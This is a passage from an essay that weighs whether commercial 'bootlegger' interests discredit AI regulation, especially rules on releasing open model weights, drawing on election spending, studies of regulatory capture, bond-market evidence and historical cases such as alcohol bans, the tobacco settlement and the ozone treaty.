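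Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. But the results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most of the Republicans Public First supported lost in that swing. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. Hiscott and Hendrycks, who work for a safety organisation that might have liked to claim the victory, concluded in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (2026) that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named corruption or the cost of living.

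Donors also choose their races, as liquor sellers did in Arkansas. If a group spends mostly on safe seats, most of its candidates will win whether or not its advertising works. The group may be paying for goodwill from people who would have won anyway, which could help it when a bill comes to a vote but would not show up in election results.

The two networks are also fighting over regulation in general, and none of their main stated aims concerns open weights. Leading the Future brings together Andreessen, who has campaigned against any restriction on open models, and the president of a company that sells closed ones. Unlike an Arkansas donation, which went for or against one ballot question, a donation to Leading the Future supports more than 40 candidates from both parties, each of whom would vote on many laws.

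### What officials hear from companies

Companies can influence policy without spending on elections or hiring lobbyists. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about regulatory capture in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials take up, and 13 described advocacy. Ten mentioned capture of academic research, and nine mentioned companies managing the information that reaches officials. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned companies' status among policymakers.

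The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that stress some goals at the expense of others. Andreessen fears nearly the opposite, that companies will capture the process to get strict rules. The interviews record the informed opinions of only 17 people about what companies attempt. They can't establish that any company changed a particular rule, and they predate the large budgets of 2025 and 2026.

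Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested one of these channels directly in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. When a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can send a written comment. A company with superior technical knowledge could use these comments to flood officials with its own evidence, a tactic known as information capture. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests related to AI. After removing duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, they had 2,664. They used a language model to extract every source cited in these comments, and checked its output against 101 comments they had marked by hand.

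Comments from universities had 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and comments from civil society groups had 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as the businesses did, so companies may be leaving the legal argument to their associations.

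Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, as an earlier public health study had found food companies doing. They found no reliable difference between types of commenter, but 38 organisations of several types accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

This is evidence against information capture through public comments alone, but citations measure influence poorly. If a company submits unpublished data about its own model, officials may value it more than ten references, but this method would not count it. Earlier research on other federal rules found that business comments had a disproportionate effect on the final text. Tran and colleagues did not examine the comments' effect, since many of the proposals have not led to a rule. They also put all businesses in one category, so their results can't show whether closed-model companies used comments to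 argue for restrictions on open models.

### Do closed-model companies lose when open models improve?

The accusation against closed-model companies assumes that open models cost them money. Market prices are one way to check this, because investors lose money if they misjudge who gains. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compares how prices moved around the releases of 23 open-weight and 24 closed models between late 2022 and 2025.

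His main evidence is the yield on US government bonds, the annual return that investors get for lending to the government. If people expect either to be much richer or to face a catastrophe, they have less reason to save now, so the government has to offer a higher return. A change in long-term yields may therefore reflect a change in what investors expect from AI.

Björkegren looks at a window from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Many windows overlap. With 47 releases and 31 days in each window, there are 1,457 window-days in a period of roughly 700 trading days, so a typical day belongs to about two windows. To separate the releases, he estimates an equation of this form:

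Δyₜ = Σαₛ + Σβₛ + μ + εₜ

Δyₜ is the change in the yield on day t. The coefficients αₛ and βₛ are the average effects on a day that falls s days from an open and a closed release, respectively. The sums include a term for every release whose window covers day t. The constant μ is the ordinary daily trend, and εₜ is the part of the change that the other terms don't explain. Adding up the αₛ over the window gives the total effect of an open release, and the βₛ do the same for a closed one.

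Fifteen days after a closed release, the yield on 30-year bonds was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points below its trend, while after an open release it was 0.11 to 0.15 points above. The statistical evidence for a difference between closed and open releases is stronger than the evidence for a rise after open releases, which was not distinguishable from the trend in some of his checks. Model performance did not explain the pattern, and neither did whether an open model was made by a Chinese company.

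Björkegren infers that investors may expect progress in open models to affect the economy differently from progress in closed ones. Open models might lead a wider range of companies to borrow and invest, for example, or investors might associate them with faster growth or greater danger. Release dates might also have coincided with other news. We can't infer from any of these explanations whether OpenAI loses customers to Llama, because the payments on a government bond don't depend on which company sells the most AI.

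Share prices would be a better test, but his results for them are too noisy to support a conclusion. For releases in 2023 and 2024, shares in Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. Meta published open models itself, so the results don't separate open companies from closed ones. When he added the releases of 2025, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that matter most to the accusation, had no publicly traded shares in this period.

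Data on prices and usage support the premise better. Björkegren cites two 2025 studies, one by Demirer and colleagues and one by Nagle and Yue, which found that open models cost 70 to 90% less than closed models of equal ability. Demirer and colleagues also found that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace shifted with their relative prices and abilities. Some customers evidently switch between the two, so a closed-model company would gain something if open models disappeared or got worse.

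However, the size of the price gap suggests that many customers don't switch. A discount of 70 to 90% on open models means that buyers of closed models pay between three and ten times as much for the same measured ability. They may value reliability, support or features that the measurements miss. Customers like these would stay with a closed model anyway, so restricting open ones would bring the company no extra sales from them. The gain from a restriction depends on how many customers would use an open model if it were available but pay for a closed one if it weren't, and neither the bond market nor the price gap shows that number.

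### Which side has more commercial money?

Most of the identifiable commercial money is on the side that opposes regulation. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave Leading the Future $75 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to the other side and Amodei personally gave $1 million, together a little over half as much. The four older companies in the table spent nearly $54 million on lobbying in 2025, and all four have fought at least one of the restrictions described in earlier sections. Microsoft also backed licensing and the GAIN AI Act, so not all of this lobbying was against regulation.

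Groups favouring regulation spent $44.4 million on the elections, so the head of one advocacy group was exaggerating when they told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Still, the pattern is nearly the reverse of the one in Arkansas. Of the three big closed developers, only Anthropic has paid for a public campaign for regulation on a comparable scale, and OpenAI's president paid for the opposing campaign.

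The bootleggers-and-Baptists model doesn't require bootleggers to outspend a rule's opponents. Among the AI cases, Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First best supports prediction 2, that firms pay for rules they gain from. The gift resembles the hidden subsidy in Shogren's model, except that Anthropic announced it. Whether Anthropic acted as a bootlegger depends on which rules Public First seeks, especially whether they would keep powerful open models off the market.

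Andreessen's version of the model requires more than one company willing to pay for regulation. If regulation would protect closed-model companies as a group, OpenAI and Google had the same reason as Anthropic to pay for it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers against competitors in recent decades, though they have often exploited existing ones. The paper predicts that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose incomes AI threatens, including educators, doctors, lawyers and the media. Unions of teachers and professors already help to fund Guardrails Alliance. These unions aren't businesses, so they don't fit the definition of a bootlegger, but their members could have a financial reason to want limits on AI that is unrelated to open weights.

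Employees' donations are the hardest to classify. Anthropic researchers who own shares in the company and fund candidates who favour regulation are close to Yandle's televangelists. But OpenAI researchers also gave to such candidates, while their company's president funded the other side. If the researchers and the president all own shares in OpenAI, that shared financial interest can't explain why they funded opposing sides.

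## Does such an alliance make a policy bad?

Andreessen and Sacks used the idea of a self-interested alliance both to explain who supports AI regulation and to argue against it. Taken literally, the argument commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its source. A model's ability to help someone build a biological weapon doesn't depend on whether Anthropic profits from warning about it.

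A more careful critic treats the alliance as a warning sign, for three reasons. Companies that stand to gain will bend the details of a rule in their favour, so the version that passes will be worse than the one the advocates wanted. The companies' testimony is weak evidence, because they would have reason to say the same thing if it were false. And an industry protected by a rule will defend it long after the rule has stopped being useful.

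A company's interest in a claim matters only where people have to take its word for it. When OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that its safeguards were "industry-leading", outsiders had little means of checking, so its interest was relevant. But anyone can work out whether Amodei is right when he says that nobody can recall published weights, so his stake in Anthropic is irrelevant.

Rules on alcohol, tobacco and the ozone layer are old enough to have results, and each had both moral and commercial supporters.

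### Sunday sales and fatal crashes

Yandle's original example, the ban on Sunday sales, has been tested fairly well. From 1995 to 2008, fourteen American states relaxed or repealed their bans on selling packaged alcohol on Sundays. If the bans had been preventing drunk driving, deaths should have risen afterwards. Stehr (2010), in *The Effect of Sunday Sales of Alcohol on Highway Crash Fatalities*, examined crash records from the 48 mainland states and found an increase only in New Mexico. He attributes the exception to the fact that drinking rose more there after the repeal, residents drive more, and alcohol is involved in a larger share of fatal crashes.

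Colorado repealed its ban on Sunday liquor sales on 1 July 2008. In *Blue Laws, DUIs and Alcohol-Related Accidents*, Yu and Kaffine found no sudden change at that date in either alcohol-related accidents or traffic citations. Earlier studies of New Mexico had found that such accidents rose by 30% or more on Sundays.

A chapter on alcohol laws published by CGO, a research centre in Utah, cites a study that found little change in fatal accidents after repeal. The chapter concludes that Yandle's theory exposes the bootleggers behind laws that would otherwise seem ineffective and outdated. That inference is hasty, because a useless law can survive through habit or religious feeling without any seller paying to keep it.

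The bans may also do some good. Temple University's *The Effect of Policies Restricting Sale of Alcohol on Sundays* (2019) summarises an expert panel's review of 14 studies. The panel concluded that allowing Sunday sales increases both drinking and crashes. Stehr had criticised earlier work of this kind because it covered single places, was out of date or failed to allow for other changes in road deaths. His objection weakens the finding on crashes more than the one on drinking. According to *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use*, a 2025 survey of earlier reviews, one extra day of sales is associated with 3.4% more alcohol per person. However, the survey rated the review that produced this figure as having a high risk of bias. Heavier drinking also causes cancer and liver disease, which do not appear in crash records.

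So the bans probably reduce drinking a little, and in most states they seem to do little or nothing for road safety. Researchers found this by comparing sales rules with drinking and deaths, without needing to know who had lobbied for the bans.

### The tobacco settlement

In 1998 the largest American cigarette companies settled lawsuits in which 46 states sought compensation for the cost of treating smokers. Yandle told Carolina Journal that the deal was worth $206 billion to the states. He said the four major producers "got a cartel", since they could double their prices and expect only limited competition. Health groups supported the settlement because they expected it to reduce smoking.

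The 1998 tobacco settlement probably did reduce smoking. The leading companies raised their wholesale price by 45 cents a pack when they signed it, which added about 20% to a shop price of a little over $2, and prices went on rising. Health economists commonly estimate that a 10% rise in price reduces cigarette consumption by about 4%, so the first increase alone should have reduced it by about 8%. Americans smoked roughly 6% fewer cigarettes in 1999 than in 1998, though some of that fall would have happened anyway because consumption was already declining. The share of adults who smoke fell from about 24% in 1998 to about 12% in 2022, but higher taxes and bans on indoor smoking caused much of that decline.

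The same price increase discouraged smokers, paid for the settlement and protected the companies' profits. Anyone who opposed the deal because cigarette makers liked it would have opposed its main health benefit.

The tobacco settlement is good evidence that interested firms distort the details of a policy. States passed laws that made companies outside the settlement pay into an escrow account for each cigarette they sold, so that they couldn't easily undercut the companies inside it. The Mercatus Center's *Bootleggers, Baptists and Televangelists*, a summary of the study by Yandle and colleagues, counts small tobacco companies and consumers among the losers, along with health groups, because states spent little of the settlement money on reducing smoking. A cigarette tax of the same size would have discouraged smokers just as much without giving established producers special terms, and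 legislators would have had to vote for it.

Even so, the protection leaked. The large companies' share of the market fell markedly after 1998, despite the measures meant to preserve it.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

The treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals is the best-known success of such an alliance. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, non-toxic gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, spent the next decade resisting regulation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

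In 1986 DuPont said it would be "prudent to limit world-wide emissions" and supported a United Nations protocol. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve CFC production by 2000. In March 1988 DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to a complete phase-out.

DuPont had good commercial reasons to change sides. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes CFCs as a business with too many factories and falling margins, partly because the United States had banned most aerosol uses in 1978. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. At five times the price, DuPont could lose four-fifths of its sales volume and still have the same revenue. But customers would not pay that much while they could buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments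 to take CFCs off the market.

Other evidence makes the profit motive look weaker. Brigitte Smith (1998), in a study of DuPont's ethics, notes that CFCs made up only 2% of the company's sales. At the profit margin she reports for the early 1980s, the $600 million business earned about $18 million a year after tax. DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, so the popular claim that it wanted a ban because they were running out can't be right. It also had no finished substitute. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), DuPont spent about $70 million looking for one in the late 1970s, then stopped. Smith found that its research spending on CFC substitutes returned to the company's normal level only in 1988, after governments had signed the treaty.

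Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, makes a similar point in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). Chemists could list plausible substitutes for CFCs as early as 1974, but these were still far from being products. In a passage quoted in *Lost in ozone again* (2011), he says the threat of regulation drove the crucial advances, which came after the political decision to cut CFCs by half.

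DuPont also feared a stricter American law. American officials were talking about an immediate cut of 85%, and a law that applied only in the United States would have left European producers free to take DuPont's customers, as the aerosol ban had. An international treaty with slower deadlines was better for the company. DuPont fits the definition of a bootlegger, but it was trying to limit a loss as well as make a gain.

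The alliance also shaped the details. The 1987 treaty left out HCFCs, related chemicals that do less damage to ozone, and producers planned to rely heavily on them. Falkner describes how DuPont and some other firms expanded HCFC production while the British company ICI moved faster into HFCs, which contain no chlorine. American and European negotiators then began to split along the same lines, with most of Europe pressing for an earlier end to HCFCs. Greenpeace complained in a case study, *Du Pont*, that the treaty protected the chemical companies' profits by letting developing countries keep using HCFCs until 2040. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to add limits on them in 2016, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains.

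But DuPont could not control what came next. Maxwell and Briscoe report that in 1990 Congress taxed the extra profits on scarce CFCs and restricted HCFCs, which DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40% of future demand. Electronics manufacturers found ways to clean circuit boards with water or to avoid cleaning them, so they stopped buying some of DuPont's most profitable CFCs.

DuPont's testimony followed its interests closely. While regulation threatened its sales, the company stressed how uncertain the science was. By March 1988, it said the treaty was too weak and would let the rate of ozone destruction more than double over the next century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The science had changed too, so DuPont may have been sincere both times. A government did not have to decide whether DuPont was sincere, because it could rely on the British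 measurements and on research flights that found the expected chlorine compound over Antarctica in 1987.

The Montreal Protocol has worked very well. It ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). The ozone hole still varies with the weather. The World Meteorological Organization (2026) found that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades, while the American agency NOAA (2026) ranked the 2026 hole seventh-largest in 48 years and attributed its size to unusual polar winds. The 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger, or roughly 10 to 20%, if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels. NOAA expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

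Maxwell and Briscoe draw a lesson nearly opposite to Andreessen's. They advise regulators to seek out and recruit companies that would gain from an environmental rule, to form what they call "coalitions of the green and the greedy".

### How long protection lasts

American beer illustrates the claim that a protected industry is hard to deregulate. After Prohibition, most states required brewers to sell through separate distributors, which made it harder for local breweries to compete with national ones. CGO reports that the number of breweries fell from 756 in 1934 to 89 in 1978, although economies of scale also helped the large brewers. The system is still in place, and distributors have fought exemptions for small brewers, for example in North Carolina, where legislators recently doubled the amount that a brewery may distribute itself.

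But the rules are now much weaker. Congress legalised home brewing in 1978, states began to allow pubs that brew their own beer, and many let small breweries deliver to shops. By 2019 the country had 8,386 breweries. Sunday bans have also been weakening for decades. In the ozone case, governments made the rules stricter over DuPont's objections. Dudley found that regulatory institutions can either reinforce or counteract companies' resistance to repeal.

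Protective rules are therefore slow to change rather than permanent. That slowness is still a serious objection for AI, because in two years ordinary models may exceed a threshold that only the most dangerous ones exceed this year. Legislators can meet this objection fairly easily by giving a rule an expiry date, so that its supporters have to justify it again.

### How far an alliance should lower confidence in a rule

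We can use Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much weight to give such an alliance as a warning sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all durable rules are good, and that alliances of bootleggers and Baptists back 60% of the bad ones and 40% of the good ones. Out of 100 rules, alliances then back 30 of the 50 bad ones and 20 of the 50 good ones. If all we know about a rule is that it has such an alliance behind it, the chance that it is good is 20 in 50, or 40%, down from 50%.

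That is a modest drop, and its size depends entirely on how much more often alliances form behind bad rules.

| Invented assumption | Bad rules with an alliance | Good rules with an alliance | Chance that a rule with an alliance is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances somewhat favour bad rules | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Alliances strongly favour bad rules | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Every durable rule needs an alliance | 100% | 100% | 50% |

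The last row is Yandle's strong claim that social regulation lasts only when both groups demand it. If he is right, good rules need bootleggers as much as bad ones do, so finding an alliance doesn't show whether a rule is good or bad. A critic who argues that every lasting rule has such an alliance can't also treat the alliance behind an AI rule as a reason to reject it.

The strong claim, that every durable rule has such an alliance behind it, is probably false. Writing for Econlib, Dwight Lee points to laws against raising prices after natural disasters. Local shops gain little from these laws, since they have to hold down their own prices too, and voters are angry enough that no organised moral campaign is needed. If some durable rules lack bootleggers, the presence of bootleggers can be some evidence about whether a rule is bad. But nobody has measured how often alliances back good and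 bad rules, and the Arkansas study shows only which campaigns won, not whether the bans did any good.

Many of the AI disputes had an alliance on each side, which changes the calculation again. Suppose opposing alliances form against 60% of good rules and 40% of bad ones, whether or not a rule has a supporting alliance. Then 12 of the 20 good rules with supporting alliances also face opposing ones, as do 12 of the 30 bad rules, so the chance that a rule with alliances on both sides is good goes back to 50%.

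Direct evidence about a rule usually tells a regulator more than the presence of either alliance. If 80% of good rules and 20% of bad ones would pass a trial, then 16 good and 6 bad rules would pass among the 50 with supporting alliances. A rule that passed would therefore have a 73% chance of being good. A regulator with limited time would do better to run the trial than to investigate the donors.

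### Four questions for a rule on open models

The three reasons for suspicion are most useful as a guide to what to check. For any rule that affects the release of model weights, a legislator could ask:

- Does the stated risk survive if we ignore every witness with money at stake?
- Does each provision reduce that risk?
- Would a design that protects established companies less work as well?
- Who would gain from having no rule?

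A law could require developers to test any model above a set level of ability before release, and forbid release if the model would seriously increase the risk of a cyberattack or a biological attack. Amodei proposed a version of this in July 2026.

Ignoring everyone with a stake in the policy means setting aside Anthropic's warnings as well as the reassurances of Nvidia, Meta and Andreessen. For cyberattacks, there is still plenty of other evidence, including the attack on South Korean banks and the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of how closely open-weight models follow closed ones. For biology, the case described earlier rests more heavily on Amodei's word. That makes it a weaker basis for banning a model, but still a good reason to have someone other than the developer test it, because a test can replace his word with results that others can check.

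Some provisions would address the risk better than others. A threshold based on a model's abilities is circular, because nobody knows whether a model is above it until someone has tested the model. Every developer would need at least a cheap screening test, and small firms would pay for it too unless the law also exempted models that cost little to train. Testing open models with their safeguards removed addresses the risk, but a duty to monitor users after release would add nothing to the tests.

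The ban on releasing a model that fails is harder to judge. If people can already download an equally capable model, blocking another one prevents little harm and mainly protects sellers of closed models. A test of added risk would therefore need to compare each new model with the best published ones, as the diffusion rule did.

Who pays for the tests greatly affects competition but not safety, since the tests are the same either way. Suppose the invented closed firm from earlier, with $20 billion in revenue, has ten rivals with $50 million each. If each test costs $10 million and every firm pays for its own, each small firm spends 20% of its revenue. If the government runs all eleven tests and recovers the $110 million through a levy on revenue, each firm pays about 0.54%. The large firm's bill rises to about $107 million, and each small firm's falls to about $270,000. A large company that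 wants testing for safety's sake has less reason to object to the levy than one that wants to burden its rivals, though any company might dislike a bill ten times as large.

Legislators could reduce the protection further by publishing the tests in advance, giving evaluators a deadline and barring them from owning shares in any developer. Without a deadline, an official could delay an open release indefinitely without finding anything wrong with the model.

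Having no rule would also benefit companies that profit from open models, however dangerous those models are, and any closed developer that skimped on testing. DuPont benefited in a similar way before 1986. Even without a law, the market would not be free of favouritism, because the government already reviews models under an unpublished framework that it agreed on with the largest companies.

Given these answers, mandatory testing is easier to defend than a ban on releasing models that fail. The ban would help closed-model companies most, but it is also what the safety argument most needs, because a failed test is of little use if the developer can publish the weights anyway. The ban's merits therefore depend on how much added danger counts as failure. Independent evaluators should answer that question, and a company's support for the ban doesn't help them do so.
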